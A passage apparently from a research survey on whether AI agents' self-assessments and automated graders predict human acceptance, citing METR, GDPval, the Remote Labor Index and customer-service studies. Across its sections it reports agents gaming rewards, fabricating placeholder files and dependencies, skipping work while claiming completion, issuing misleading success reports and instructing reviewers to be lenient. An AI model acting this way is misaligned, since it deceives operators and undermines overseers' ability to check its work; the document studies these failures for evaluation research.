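A second evaluator helps most when it errs on different work from the first. Take the lenient evaluator from the earlier example, which approved 60% of the bad deliverables and rejected 5% of the good ones. Now add another with the same error rates, and approve a deliverable only if both evaluators do. If each evaluator errs with probability *p* and their errors have a correlation of *ρ*, the chance that both err on the same deliverable is:

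*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

Each evaluator approves bad work with probability *p* = 0.6. If their errors are independent (*ρ* = 0), both approve 36% of the 400 bad deliverables, or 144. If their errors have a correlation of 0.56, both approve 0.36 + 0.56 × 0.24, or about 49%, which is 198 deliverables.

| | Bad work approved (of 400) | Good work rejected (of 600) | False approval share |
|---|---|---|---|
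| One evaluator | 240 | 30 | 29.6% |
| Two, with independent errors | 144 | 59 | 21.0% |
| Two, with an error correlation of 0.56 | 198 | 43 | 26.2% |

The second check takes the same resources in both cases, but it stops 96 false approvals when the errors are independent and 42 when they are correlated.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses and compared their choices with a benchmark's reference answers. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. For estimating an average error rate, *n* judges with an average correlation of *ρ* are worth *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. These three had an average correlation of 0.56, so they were worth about 1.4 independent judges. A group of ten judges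 built from smaller open models had a correlation of 0.21 and was worth about 3.5.

Some of the correlation among the leading models may come from mistakes in the reference answers, because accurate judges would all disagree with a wrong reference answer. The study also compared judges with one another, not with the agent whose work they were judging. But an agent and its evaluator can also miss the same problem, for example if both misunderstand how a software library behaves.

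Buying the second model from another company may not help much. Hossain and colleagues found that errors had an average correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between Gemini models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) did find that models from the same developer share more errors, but it found that more accurate models generally do too. Leading models and small open ones shared few errors (a correlation of 0.07), but the small models were much less accurate. A majority vote of six leading and five small models was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On a second set of comparisons, about safety, the mixed group did better (71.3% against 68.0%).

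### Training that rewards looking finished

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader can measure only a stand-in for what the developer wants. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) explains that in coding, the score usually comes from hidden tests, and that passing them only approximates a correct fix. If an agent earns the score without doing the intended task, which is called reward hacking, training reinforces that behaviour just as it would reinforce a real solution.

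*Maco-RL* (2026) describes an early training run in which agents found copies of the solution in places such as leftover build files. This happened in 12.33% of attempts at one set of coding tasks, and these attempts made up 42.84% of those that earned a reward. The developers then removed the copies they had found and protected the test files.

*Tmax* (2026) describes a model that accidentally deleted the documents it was supposed to extract invoice data from. The model then created placeholder files under the same names and wrote the invoice table by hand, reasoning that the evaluation "likely checks the final state". The attempt scored zero, and a light check of the results found only one other clear case.

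Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether training makes a model favour its grader over its user. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, they gave OpenAI's o3 conflicting assumptions about what users want and what the grader rewards. According to Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, o3 strongly favoured the grader, and increasingly so as training progressed. Rogero found mixed results on whether more capable models reward-hack more often.

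*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an essay from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, calls the resulting behaviour "apparent-success-seeking". Its author had mainly used Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on long tasks that were hard to check. When told to complete a small research project thoroughly, Opus 4.5 often skipped substantial parts without mentioning it. Its reports on large tasks tended to list at length what it had done, sometimes with check marks. But when the author asked directly whether it had completed all the instructions, it typically admitted at once that it hadn't.

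The author suspects that graders of hard-to-check tasks rewarded models for leaving out the parts where they might visibly fail. This guess is based on one person's experience with models that have since been superseded, and the author expected the behaviour to become much less common within a year.

Such training can mislead an evaluator as well as a person, since confident closing messages sway automated judges. The essay's author found that agents' write-ups sometimes convinced reviewing agents of false achievements, occasionally even when the reviewer had instructions to look for that exact type of cheating. Reviews could also rank runs wrongly, because runs in which the agent cheated looked better but accomplished less.

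### Requirements the operator never stated

Suppose two operators make the same request for a brief on car charging and receive the same brief. One wanted a neutral summary and the other wanted a recommendation, but neither said so. An evaluator that sees only the request and the brief can guess what most people want, but it has to return the same verdict for both operators. If one would accept the brief and the other would reject it, that verdict is wrong for one of them, however capable the evaluator is.

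In one real project, an evaluator approved a game maker that a developer at Anthropic had agents build, after checking it against the planning agent's list of 16 features. When the developer used it, nothing explained that they had to create characters before filling a level, and they got stuck in a generated level behind a wall too high to jump. Most people would expect a game maker to avoid both problems without having to ask. The developer blamed the first problem on the model's weak intuition about products, not on a failure of the checking.

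None of these studies measured how many false approvals come from unstated requirements. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two kinds of automated judge disagreed with human raters in the same places. It lists unstated conventions as one possible reason, alongside shared training and overly literal reading, but its data couldn't separate them. Simulated users have also given low ratings to work that met every recorded requirement.

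### Reviewing in a fresh conversation or with another model

Moving the review to a fresh conversation largely fixes the leniency that Khullar and colleagues measured. It costs somewhat more, because a review in the same conversation can reuse earlier processing. It doesn't help with errors that the model would miss in any conversation, which is consistent with Song's test with planted errors, where a single fresh review had no advantage. Song claims that fresh reviews have an advantage over repeated reviews in the same session, but this may come partly from a difference in the language of the reviews.

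Using a different model as the reviewer did help in one experiment. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), one model answered questions, a reviewer accepted or rejected each answer, and the first model revised the rejected ones. When a model reviewed its own answers, it caught more errors than any other reviewer but rejected 35% of the correct answers, and accuracy did not improve significantly. A reviewer from another model family caught fewer errors but produced the only significant gain in accuracy. Its rejections led to a repair 43% of the time, compared with 15% for self-review. The reviewer's capability may matter more than its model family, as the paper's title suggests.

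In self-review, the first model rejected 18 of its correct answers. It left 15 unchanged and altered three, all of which became wrong. If it had changed all 18, accuracy would have dropped below the level without review.

*Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports similar damage on a smaller scale. When the model Qwen-27B reviewed its own answers to 18 questions about images, it corrected one mistake and made two right answers wrong. When it reviewed them with cropped images, it corrected two mistakes and made four right answers wrong. One question asked which side of a girl faced a car, and both reviews changed the correct answer, "back", to "left".

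### Telling the reviewer to find bugs

Telling an evaluator to find problems can make it check the work more thoroughly. In the OpenLibrary case, Kaddour and colleagues' standard reviewer missed the fault and gave the fix an 85% chance of success. The reviewer they told to find problems noticed the fault and gave the fix a 25% chance. The extra scrutiny raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52.

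Much of the effect may be general pessimism. GPT's estimates fell by 11 points for working repairs and 12 for failed ones, so the prompt made GPT no better at telling them apart. A statistical rescaling would have corrected the average more easily. Claude's estimates fell by 8 points for working repairs and 16 for failed ones, and Gemini's fell by 5 and 18. The larger drops for failed repairs suggest that these two models found real faults, but neither model's difference is statistically significant.

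Redwood Research's essay adds that reviewers miss cheating more often if nobody tells them what kind to look for. It also warns against letting the working agent start its own reviewers, because the agent sometimes gives them instructions that make them more lenient.

### Running the work

An executable check doesn't depend on whether a repair looks plausible, but it has to test the result the operator cares about. In one part of Huang and colleagues' study, ten models wrote code to control a robot arm through five goals in a row. Of 100 attempts, 65 ran into a code error. Of those, 62 later ran code without an error, but only three of the 65 completed all five goals. Whether the code ran would therefore have been a very poor test of whether the robot did the job. In another task, two models issued a command to sit on a couch, reported that they were seated and stopped, but both failed the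 simulator's own check.

When the Anthropic developer's evaluator used the music program, it found that the record button switched on and off without recording anything, and that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline. It could report these faults only because it tried the functions.

A passing test can still mislead if the agent can make it pass without doing the intended work. Rogero cites an audit by the coding company Cursor, in which a model judged that 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successful solutions on one benchmark had retrieved a known fix instead of working one out. In *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026), agents setting up software replaced missing components with invented ones and, in the first test, reported success. Forbidding this made it less common, but some agents broke the rule just after quoting it. Tests are safer when the agent can't read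 or change them and has no access to an existing solution.

### Agreeing the criteria with the operator

Only the operator can supply requirements that are missing from the request. The Anthropic developer did this for web design by writing four criteria (design quality, originality, craft and functionality) and giving the evaluator sample designs with detailed scores. The phrase "museum quality" in the criteria had the side effect of pushing the designs towards a similar look. In the software projects, the two agents agreed on the criteria themselves, so those criteria couldn't add anything that only the developer knew.

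The developer also had to correct how the evaluator applied the criteria. In early runs, it found real faults, then argued that they were minor and approved the work. The developer searched its logs for verdicts they disagreed with and rewrote its instructions, repeating this for several rounds before the grading seemed reasonable. This is a rare comparison between an agent's evaluator and the person the work was for, but the developer did not publish how often the two disagreed before or after the changes.

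For the game maker, the whole arrangement cost over 20 times as much as a single agent, but it produced a game the developer could play, and the single agent did not. This compares only one run of each, and the more expensive run also had a planning agent, so we can't attribute the improvement to the evaluator alone. With a newer model, the developer found the evaluator unnecessary for tasks the model could already do reliably, but still useful for harder ones.

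Even after the tuning, the evaluator missed small layout faults, awkward interactions and bugs in features it hadn't explored thoroughly. Agreeing on criteria in advance also works only for requirements the operator can name at that point. For example, the developer discovered that the game maker lacked guidance only when trying to build a level.

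## Do the people who must use the work accept what automated checks pass?

Tests and activity logs can show that an agent's report is false, but not whether anyone would use the work. In several studies, qualified people judged the work: maintainers of software projects, professionals assessing work from their own occupation, reviewers acting as clients, and researchers who had already studied the agent's question. In the two studies that allow a count, they rejected more than half of what an automated check had passed. These people are still substitutes for an operator, because none of them had ordered the work from the agent. The automated check was also usually an outside test or grader, not the agent's own evaluator.

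### Code changes that passed their tests

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, published the most direct comparison in March 2026. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems from open-source software projects. An agent changes the code, and an automated grader runs tests on the change. According to the news site The Decoder, companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI have regularly cited their scores on the benchmark to show their models' progress.

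METR recruited four maintainers, the developers who decide which changes enter a project. Two worked on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 changes written by five models, the oldest being Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5. They reviewed them on GitHub, as they would a real contribution, and METR did not tell them who or what had written each change. They either accepted each change or asked for revisions, giving a main reason when they asked for revisions, and estimated how close the change was to being acceptable.

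In the main comparison, the maintainers saw only changes that had passed the tests, and METR counted the rest as rejected. To check that assumption, METR also showed them 31 changes that had failed, covering 27 problems. The tests had rejected a valid change for only one of those problems.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes that people had written and the projects had really merged, meaning that they had added them to their code. They accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore treated 68% as the most that any author could expect, and divided the models' acceptance rates by it:

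adjusted acceptance rate = recorded acceptance rate ÷ 0.68

If maintainers accepted 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted acceptance rate is 50%. The test scores need no such adjustment because all the human-written changes pass the tests.

On average, the models' test scores were 24.2 percentage points (standard error 2.7) higher than their adjusted acceptance rates and 34.9 points higher than their unadjusted rates. These gaps imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58% of the problems and that the maintainers accepted its change on about 23%, or 33% after adjustment. The maintainers therefore rejected about 61% of the changes that had passed, or about 42% after adjusting for the baseline, although METR's summary puts the adjusted share at roughly half.

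METR also expressed the gap in time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 50 minutes when judged by the tests and 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers. These estimates are rough because most of the benchmark's tasks are similar in length, but METR considers the large difference between the two horizons solid.

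### Were the maintainers too fussy?

Maintainers accepted 68% of the 47 human-written changes, even though their projects had already accepted all of them. Someone who trusts the tests could cite this as some support for the view that maintainers are inconsistent and hard to please.

Fussiness on that scale can't explain the whole gap, though. If it did, the maintainers would have accepted human-written changes about as rarely as test-passing changes from the models, but they accepted 68% of the human-written changes and about 39% of the models'. The 68% baseline is imprecise because it rests on 47 changes, and METR's error margins don't account for that uncertainty. Sampling error alone would allow a true figure from about 55% to 80%. The adjusted gap would then be between 16 and 29 points, which is still large.

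The maintainers could also have recognised some of the merged changes, or guessed from the style that a model had written others. Recognising merged changes would have raised the baseline and made the models look worse by comparison. METR tested whether the maintainers became stricter or more lenient as they saw more attempts at the same problem, and found no sign of either.

Their ratings of progress suggest that many refusals were over finishing touches. On average, they rated the human-written changes about 90% of the way to acceptable, and they rated around 85% of these changes at 80% or higher. METR repeated the comparison, counting any change rated at 80% or higher as a pass so that small complaints would not fail it. The unadjusted gap fell from 34.9 points to 23.8, so about two-thirds of it remained.

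The gap also appeared in every project, at 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest after adjustment. Sphinx and pytest each had one maintainer, so the large gap for pytest may reflect one strict reviewer.

Dividing by 0.68 corrects for only one kind of human error. It treats the maintainers as an evaluator with a sensitivity of 68% and a specificity of 100%, which sometimes refuses good work but never accepts bad work. Suppose they also accepted one bad change in ten. With *x* as the share of test-passing changes that deserve acceptance, the formula for an evaluator's reported share gives:

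0.39 = 0.68*x* + 0.10(1 − *x*)

This puts *x* at about 50%, compared with 58% under METR's adjustment. The tests would then look worse, because some acceptances would be mistakes. METR had no set of changes known to be bad, so it couldn't measure how often bad changes were accepted.

The adjusted figure estimates how many changes meet the standard that the projects apply to human contributors. An operator who wants to predict how often the person reading the next change will send it back should use the unadjusted 61%, because that person's inconsistency also affects the decision. A majority vote among several reviewers can reduce random inconsistency. If each of three reviewers independently accepted a good change 68% of the time, the majority would accept it about 76% of the time. A majority vote doesn't help if the reviewers share an unreasonable standard, and it may overrule the one person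 whose preferences matter.

### What the tests missed

METR sorted the refusals by their main reason. Some changes didn't resolve the reported problem or had bugs of their own, some broke other parts of the program, and some worked but were badly written, for example long-winded or out of line with the project's conventions. The mix varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more passing changes that didn't do what they were meant to. Claude Opus 4 had fewer outright failures and more changes whose only fault was poor code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Claude models in that respect.

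Better tests could catch a change that doesn't solve the problem. It is harder to test whether a change follows the project's conventions, though an evaluator may be able to infer some of them from the existing code.

### How far the result reaches

METR also found what it calls weak evidence that the gap was growing, though a constant gap fits the data about as well. Adjusted acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores, which would mean that tests were becoming a worse guide as models improved. But the standard error was 5.5, and the trend comes from five models. When METR kept only the four models that were the best available when released, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, acceptance rose faster than the test scores.

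Each agent had a single attempt, while a human contributor usually revises a change after comments. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of acceptable work, and it expects that better instructions could fix many of the quality problems. The limit of one attempt matters less when judging an agent's verdict on its own work, because that verdict applies to the version the agent hands over. If an agent calls a change finished and a maintainer has to explain what is wrong with it, the verdict was mistaken even if the next version is fine.

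The review also differed from ordinary practice. The changes were to an old version of the code, so the maintainers couldn't run the project's usual automatic tests and style checks. Instead, METR told them that the changes had passed a grader. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, which they would normally expect a contributor to write, so real acceptance could have been lower. The newest model in the review dates from late 2025, and maintainers might accept more from 2026 models or change their standards as they see more AI-written code.

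An earlier METR comparison, from 2025, had similar aims but covered 18 tasks and one model, and METR's own staff did the reviewing. Its tasks were far larger, with human solutions changing more than 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the later study. METR doesn't treat the two results as strictly comparable, and the later result applies mainly to small repairs.

In February 2026, before METR's study appeared, OpenAI announced that it had stopped using SWE-bench Verified and published an audit of the benchmark. In a later analysis of coding benchmarks, OpenAI explains that projects write such tests to confirm one particular change, so the tests can fail a different solution that works equally well. METR's maintainers mostly exposed the opposite error, in which tests pass work that maintainers would reject, and the same set of tests can have both faults. If the tests wrongly failed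 more changes than METR's small check suggested, the models' true acceptance rates would be somewhat higher, but the maintainers would still have refused changes that passed.

### Experts comparing finished documents

Unlike code, most office work has no tests, so the automatic check is a language model that reads the result. In *GDPval*, a study for OpenAI, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) compared such a grader with human experts. They collected tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing, retail and manufacturing, and published 220 of them. For each task, an expert in the occupation saw the request and ranked unlabelled deliverables, one of which was by a human professional. An expert's first grading of a task took 109 minutes on average, so it is closer to a considered judgement than to an immediate reaction on receiving the work.

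The grader was a model based on GPT-5 that made the same comparisons. Patwardhan and colleagues scored each judgement 1 if the AI's deliverable was better, 0 if the human's was better and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two judgements is 1 minus the difference between their scores, so a tie and a clear preference count as half agreement. On this measure, agreement was 65.7% between the grader and an expert, and 70.8% between two experts.

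Two graders who tossed a coin would agree about half the time, so the five-point difference between the grader and a second expert is larger than it looks. The experts were only about 21 points above chance and the grader about 16, roughly three-quarters as far. Agreement also depends on which model did the work. It was highest for weak models, whose deliverables are easy to tell from a professional's, so those results are the least informative about the close decisions that matter most with good models.

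The grader was also less reliable on deliverables from OpenAI's stronger models, which are related to it. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to self-preference, so the average of 65.7% may be too high for an agent that grades its own work. The developers recommend human experts as the main graders and don't consider the automated grader a full substitute for them.

An expert who prefers the human's version may still find the AI's usable. Patwardhan and colleagues took comparisons in which an expert had preferred a professional's work to GPT-5's and asked other experts how bad GPT-5's was. About 29% of the ratings called it unfit for use, including roughly 3% that called it catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis. Another 23% disagreed with the first expert and preferred GPT-5's version. The rest, nearly half, found it usable but weaker than the professional's. A grader that predicted only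 experts' preferences would therefore be a poor guide to whether an operator could use the work.

Agreement can be much higher when people answer narrower questions. *MKA* (2026), a set of professional tasks for agents, divides each task into pass-or-fail criteria for the deliverable. An automated rater agreed with human raters on 96.2% of these verdicts, and the humans agreed with one another on 99.8%, by the same kind of measure that GDPval uses. Three people gave identical answers on 99.7% of the criteria, so the criteria left very little room for interpretation.

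High agreement on individual criteria doesn't settle whether someone would accept the whole deliverable. If an assignment had 20 criteria and the errors were independent, a rater that matched a person on each criterion 96.2% of the time would match on all 20 only 46% of the time. The criteria may also leave out what the operator cares about. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, tried detailed criteria for freelance projects and found that work could satisfy them and still fall below professional standards, particularly in design. They instead asked whether a reasonable client would accept the result.

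### Would a client accept it?

The Remote Labor Index contains 240 projects, mostly work that freelancers had done and sold through the job platform Upwork. The projects include animations, floor plans, product designs, audio editing and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. Three evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide by majority. To pass, the AI's work must satisfy the brief at least as well as the professional's does and be acceptable to a reasonable client. This standard is stricter than acceptance alone, because a real client might accept slightly worse work at a much lower price.

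When Mazeika and colleagues published the index in October 2025, evaluators accepted 2.5% of the best agent's projects. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* now lists acceptance rates of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, and The Decoder reported a top rate of 16.1% in the summer, before a small revision. The best rate has risen more than sixfold in under a year, but evaluators still reject about five of every six projects from the best agent.

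In a review of roughly 400 of the original evaluations, Mazeika and colleagues found poor quality in 45.6% of the deliverables, missing parts in 35.7%, damaged or unusable files in 17.6% and inconsistencies in 14.8%. Some deliverables had more than one of these problems. One agent supplied eight seconds of video when the brief asked for eight minutes. A simple script could catch a video that short or a file that won't open. Many other failures arose because the agents couldn't check work that one has to look at or operate, such as a building model or a game.

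The evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but when nearly all the work fails, people can agree just by rejecting everything. Two evaluators who each accepted 3% of projects at random would agree 94% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues provided a better safeguard by auditing every deliverable the evaluators had marked as successful. When evaluators did the harder task of comparing two agents' deliverables, they gave the same answer 56.9% of the time, against 33% by chance, but chose opposite winners in only 5.9% of cases.

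The evaluators also averaged only 11.4 minutes per decision, so their verdicts are closer to satisfaction at delivery than to considered judgement. A client who went on to build from the floor plan might find faults they had missed.

The index's developers later tried to replace the human evaluators with an automated judge. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes how the judge opens both deliverables in real applications, inspects them and decides whether a client would accept the AI's work. The developers set its pass mark so that its acceptance rate for four older models matched the human evaluators' rate of 3.3%. When they applied it to two newer models, it accepted far too much of their work.

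The table compares these results with METR's. The last column gives the false approval share, with the reviewers standing in for the operator. For the freelance projects, this share is a minimum because it assumes that the judge had passed every project the people accepted.

| Work | Automated check passed | People accepted | Passed work that people rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code changes, average of five models (METR) | 58% | 23% | 61% |
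| Freelance projects, GPT-5.5 (Center for AI Safety) | 17.9% | 6.25% | at least 65% |
| Freelance projects, Claude Opus 4.8 (Center for AI Safety) | 18.8% | 8.33% | at least 56% |

The judge still ranked the agents in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90, so it could help a developer see which agent is ahead, but not how much of the work a client would accept. A pass mark that suits one generation of agents can be wrong for the next, perhaps because better agents make mistakes that are harder to see. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make the attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom that it submitted. The 3D model the picture was supposed to show was misshapen and had no surface textures. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right software and look around it, and the Center for AI Safety argues that automated judges are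 weak at the same computer skills as the agents they grade.

### When the task is less clearly defined

Both GDPval and the Remote Labor Index give the agent everything it needs in writing. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in their Epoch AI analysis, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, that such well-defined, self-contained tasks are easier to automate than a whole job. Such tasks are also easier to check automatically, because a grader can compare the work with a full set of instructions. When Patwardhan and colleagues shortened GDPval's requests to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find certain data or how to format the result, experts rated GPT-5's work lower. An evaluator that saw only the short request would have lacked the same details.

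Research is an extreme case, since nobody can write down in advance what a good answer contains. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers. The papers' original authors graded the results. The agents completed all the engineering without human help but did not make substantial progress on the questions.

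A check on whether the code ran would have found few problems in either project. The authors understood the questions better than almost any other reviewer could, though they may also have favoured answers that resembled their own. The study shows that an agent can finish every technical step without answering the person's question, but two projects are too few to estimate how often this happens.

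### The agent's own verdict beside the operator's

None of these studies reports an agent's own verdict and its actual operator's judgement on the same deliverables. Two of them came close.

Patwardhan and colleagues ran an experiment in which they told GPT-5 to check its work thoroughly before submitting it. It had to turn each page or slide into an image, look for cut-off or overlapping text, compare the result with the request, and repeat the checks after any repair. The agent inspected its files visually in 97% of runs, up from 15%. The black squares that had spoiled more than half of its PDF files disappeared. Yet 64% of its PowerPoint files still had serious formatting errors, down from 86%, and experts preferred its work only five percentage points more often.

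Under the same instructions, the agent had to end by rating, from 0 to 100, its confidence that the submission was correct, well formatted and in line with the request. Experts graded work produced this way, so the data for comparing the agent's confidence with the grades may exist, but the paper doesn't make that comparison.

In the newer Remote Labor Index runs, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent an internal critic, a separate agent that examined each deliverable as a demanding client would. It did this because it had found that agents were too optimistic about their own work. The working agent revised until the critic accepted the work or the project reached its spending limit, which was $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5. The developers say this improved the results.

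They don't say how often the critic was satisfied, but the human results limit how accurate it can have been. If the critic approved a share *A* of the deliverables and people accepted 15.8%, the false approval share is at least:

1 − 0.158 ÷ *A*

For Fable 5, this comes to 68% if the critic approved half of the deliverables and 80% if it approved four-fifths. The higher figure is probably more accurate, because the developers chose budgets that would not run out on too many projects. This estimate still depends on evaluators who demanded professional-quality work, and a paying client with a smaller budget might have kept some of what the evaluators rejected.

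## Is the operator's own satisfaction a sound standard?

An operator can be pleased with work that failed, or unhappy with work that met every stated requirement. An agent's assessment could therefore predict the operator's satisfaction well and still be a poor guide to whether the job was done. For the same reason, reviewers who reject work that an automated check has passed may be wrong, though it is natural to side with them.

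### Pleasant conversations, failed tasks

Bodhwani and colleagues had three people rate 150 customer-service conversations between an agent and a simulated customer. A largely automatic check had established whether each airline or retail task succeeded. The raters saw only the messages a customer would see and didn't know the outcome or which agent was involved. A panel rating of at least 5 out of 7 counted as satisfaction.

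The panel was satisfied with 40 conversations, and in 23 of those (57.5%) the task had failed. The figure means little until one compares it with the failure rate for all 150 conversations, which was 57.3%. The published counts give the full picture:

| | Task succeeded | Task failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel satisfied | 17 | 23 | 40 |
| Panel not satisfied | 47 | 63 | 110 |
| Total | 64 | 86 | 150 |

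The panel was satisfied with 26.6% of the successful conversations and 26.7% of the failed ones. Picking 40 conversations at random would have found the successes equally well, so satisfaction carried no information about success in this sample.

With only forty conversations, sampling error alone would allow a true failure rate for such conversations of about 42% to 71%. The full range of ratings gives a firmer result. Their AUC was 0.44, slightly worse than guessing, and a rough calculation from the group sizes puts it between 0.35 and 0.53. The raters agreed well with one another, so careless rating doesn't explain the result. Their answers on respect, clarity, helpfulness and whether they would return didn't track success either, but these answers mostly rose and fell together and probably reflect a single overall impression.

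The study's design explains much of this. The raters were reading transcripts and had no stake in the outcome. Their instructions were to rate the feeling of being served, with a warning that an agent can feel great to deal with without solving the problem. The researchers had also deliberately limited some of the agents. One could take only six steps per conversation and never completed a task, yet the panel gave it an average rating of 4.6, higher than seven of the eight agents that worked normally. A real customer would presumably have noticed that the task wasn't done. The result therefore applies to first impressions of a conversation and doesn't show that a customer's considered judgement would be equally uninformative.

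### What a judge gains from seeing the agent's actions

A language model that also read the agent's tool calls did better. On a larger set of about 3,700 conversations, its scores separated successes from failures with an AUC of 0.73, compared with 0.49 for a model that played the customer and read only the visible messages. The first model was also given the task, and its rubric put company policy and solving the problem ahead of politeness, so the tool calls may not explain the whole difference.

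Its advantage was smaller on the 150 conversations that the panel had rated. It approved 63 of them, and 30 of those 63 (47.6%) had failed. This rate is only about ten percentage points below the failure rate of the whole sample.

A judge that could see the agent's tool calls caught the agent's failure in one case but missed it in another. In the first, a customer asked an airline's agent to rebook a trip to the cheapest business-class fare without changing the dates. The new booking didn't match the required one, but the simulated customer thanked the agent warmly, and a model that read only the messages gave the conversation 7 out of 7. The judge gave it 1. In the second, a shopper asked the agent to change all her pending T-shirt orders to one style. The agent left an order unchanged but reported that both changes were complete. The panel gave this conversation 5.5, and the judge gave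 it 7.

### Rankings and repairs

The same judge ranked the 25 agents well overall, but it preferred the worse agent in 31% of pairs whose success rates were within ten points of each other. Such close pairs make up 55% of all pairs among the better half of the agents.

Ratings based on impressions can still rank agents that differ widely in ability. The model that read only the visible messages rated the worse agent higher in 30% of close pairs, but in only about 10% of the others. Its average rating for an agent is therefore some evidence of the agent's ability, although its rating of a single conversation is almost no evidence of whether that task succeeded.

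Bodhwani and colleagues tried several ways to improve the judge's ranking. Averaging four judges left the error rate on close pairs at 31%, because the judges tended to get the same pairs wrong. When the judge could decline to choose between two scores that were too close, the error rate fell to 14.8%, but the judge then ranked fewer than half of the close pairs.

They also used the human ratings to adjust the judge's scores for each type of simulated customer, such as impatient or anxious. On the data used to make the adjustment, the scores' correlation with task success rose from 0.71 to 0.80. On a customer type left out of that data, the correlation was 0.68, lower than with no adjustment.

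One likely reason is that satisfaction depended on who the customer was. Agents succeeded equally often with anxious customers and with sceptical ones who haggled over every fee, but the two groups' average satisfaction ratings differed by 1.2 points out of 7. There is little reason to expect a correction fitted to some customers to suit others, especially if the human ratings it is based on are unrelated to success.

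### Completed tasks that disappoint

The opposite mismatch appears in PersonaCUABench, whose simulated users have detailed profiles and put standard website tasks into their own words. They gave the top rating of 5 to only 62.7% of the runs that met every requirement of the original task. When the agent received the original instruction and the rater had no profile, the share was 84.1%.

Part of this gap may come from wishes that users expressed but the original task did not include. Raters with profiles may also be harder to please. The comparison can't separate these explanations, because both the request and the rater changed. Among users with profiles, the share of top ratings ranged from 54.9% for busy professionals to 76.3% for young adults, so work that passed the same check pleased some users much more than others.

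One busy user wanted a simple dinner from a shop's buy-one-get-one offers. The agent suggested pork chops or steak, with bacon or sausage. The suggestion met three of the four requirements, but the user rated it 2 out of 5, citing the list of options. The requirements score doesn't reflect that the agent left her with the decision she wanted it to make.

A checker can also test for requirements the user never requested. In a case that Li and colleagues describe, the original task named three businesses, but an older user asked only for a gym nearby. The agent found a different gym, which satisfied the user but failed every requirement. The user's satisfaction is the better standard here because the checker tested the original task instead of the user's request.

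### Failed tasks that look finished

When the simulated users looked at the site, the share of failed action tasks they judged done fell from 56% to 27%. In many of the tasks counted as failed, the agent had paused because the user asked it to, for example so the user could review a draft before it was sent. The drop therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the users discovered real failures.

Li and colleagues examined 343 failed runs in which the same model had done better with the original instruction. The table separates the requested stops from the other failures. The last column covers only tasks that change something on a site.

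| Why the check failed | Runs | Judged done at delivery | Judged done after seeing the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent stopped where the user had asked it to | 138 | 62% | 7% |
| Other failure, with an accurate final report | 130 | 41% | 24% |
| Other failure, with a misleading final report | 75 | 55% | 33% |

Ratings fell most in runs where the simulated user had asked the agent to stop before the final step, and most of that drop is an artefact. The simulated user still had the original instruction, which called for the final step, so when it saw that nothing had been sent, it judged the run by that instruction instead of by its own request to wait. A real operator would probably remember asking for a draft. For these runs, the first rating better shows whether the agent served the user, and Li and colleagues treat it that way.

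The other failures are better evidence that checking helps. In those 205 runs, the share judged done fell from 46% at delivery to 27% after the user saw the site. Across all action tasks requested by users with profiles, the ratings became better at separating successes from failures, with AUC rising from 0.62 to 0.76.

Misleading reports appear to have raised satisfaction. Users judged the task done in 55% of failed runs with a misleading report, compared with 41% of those with an accurate one. The runs may also have differed in other ways, since nobody varied the report while keeping the work the same. Agents misreported failed action tasks at rates that varied widely by model, from 6% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 14% for GPT-6 Astra to 39% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

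The ratings are rough. The simulated user gave 5 out of 5 to an agent that held back a job offer until the price was confirmed, but only 2 to another agent that did the same, complaining in effect that nobody had been hired. On 22 of the tasks, two human annotators gave exactly the same delivery rating as the simulated user only about 37% of the time, though they were within one point nearly 80% of the time. The annotators were outsiders too, so their ratings don't show what a real user would have thought.

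### Real people in the customer's place

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, 451 people in the United States played customers in 165 airline and retail tasks, with an agent running on GPT-5.2. Each participant followed a written role, ended the chat when the task seemed finished, and then said whether the agent had completed it.

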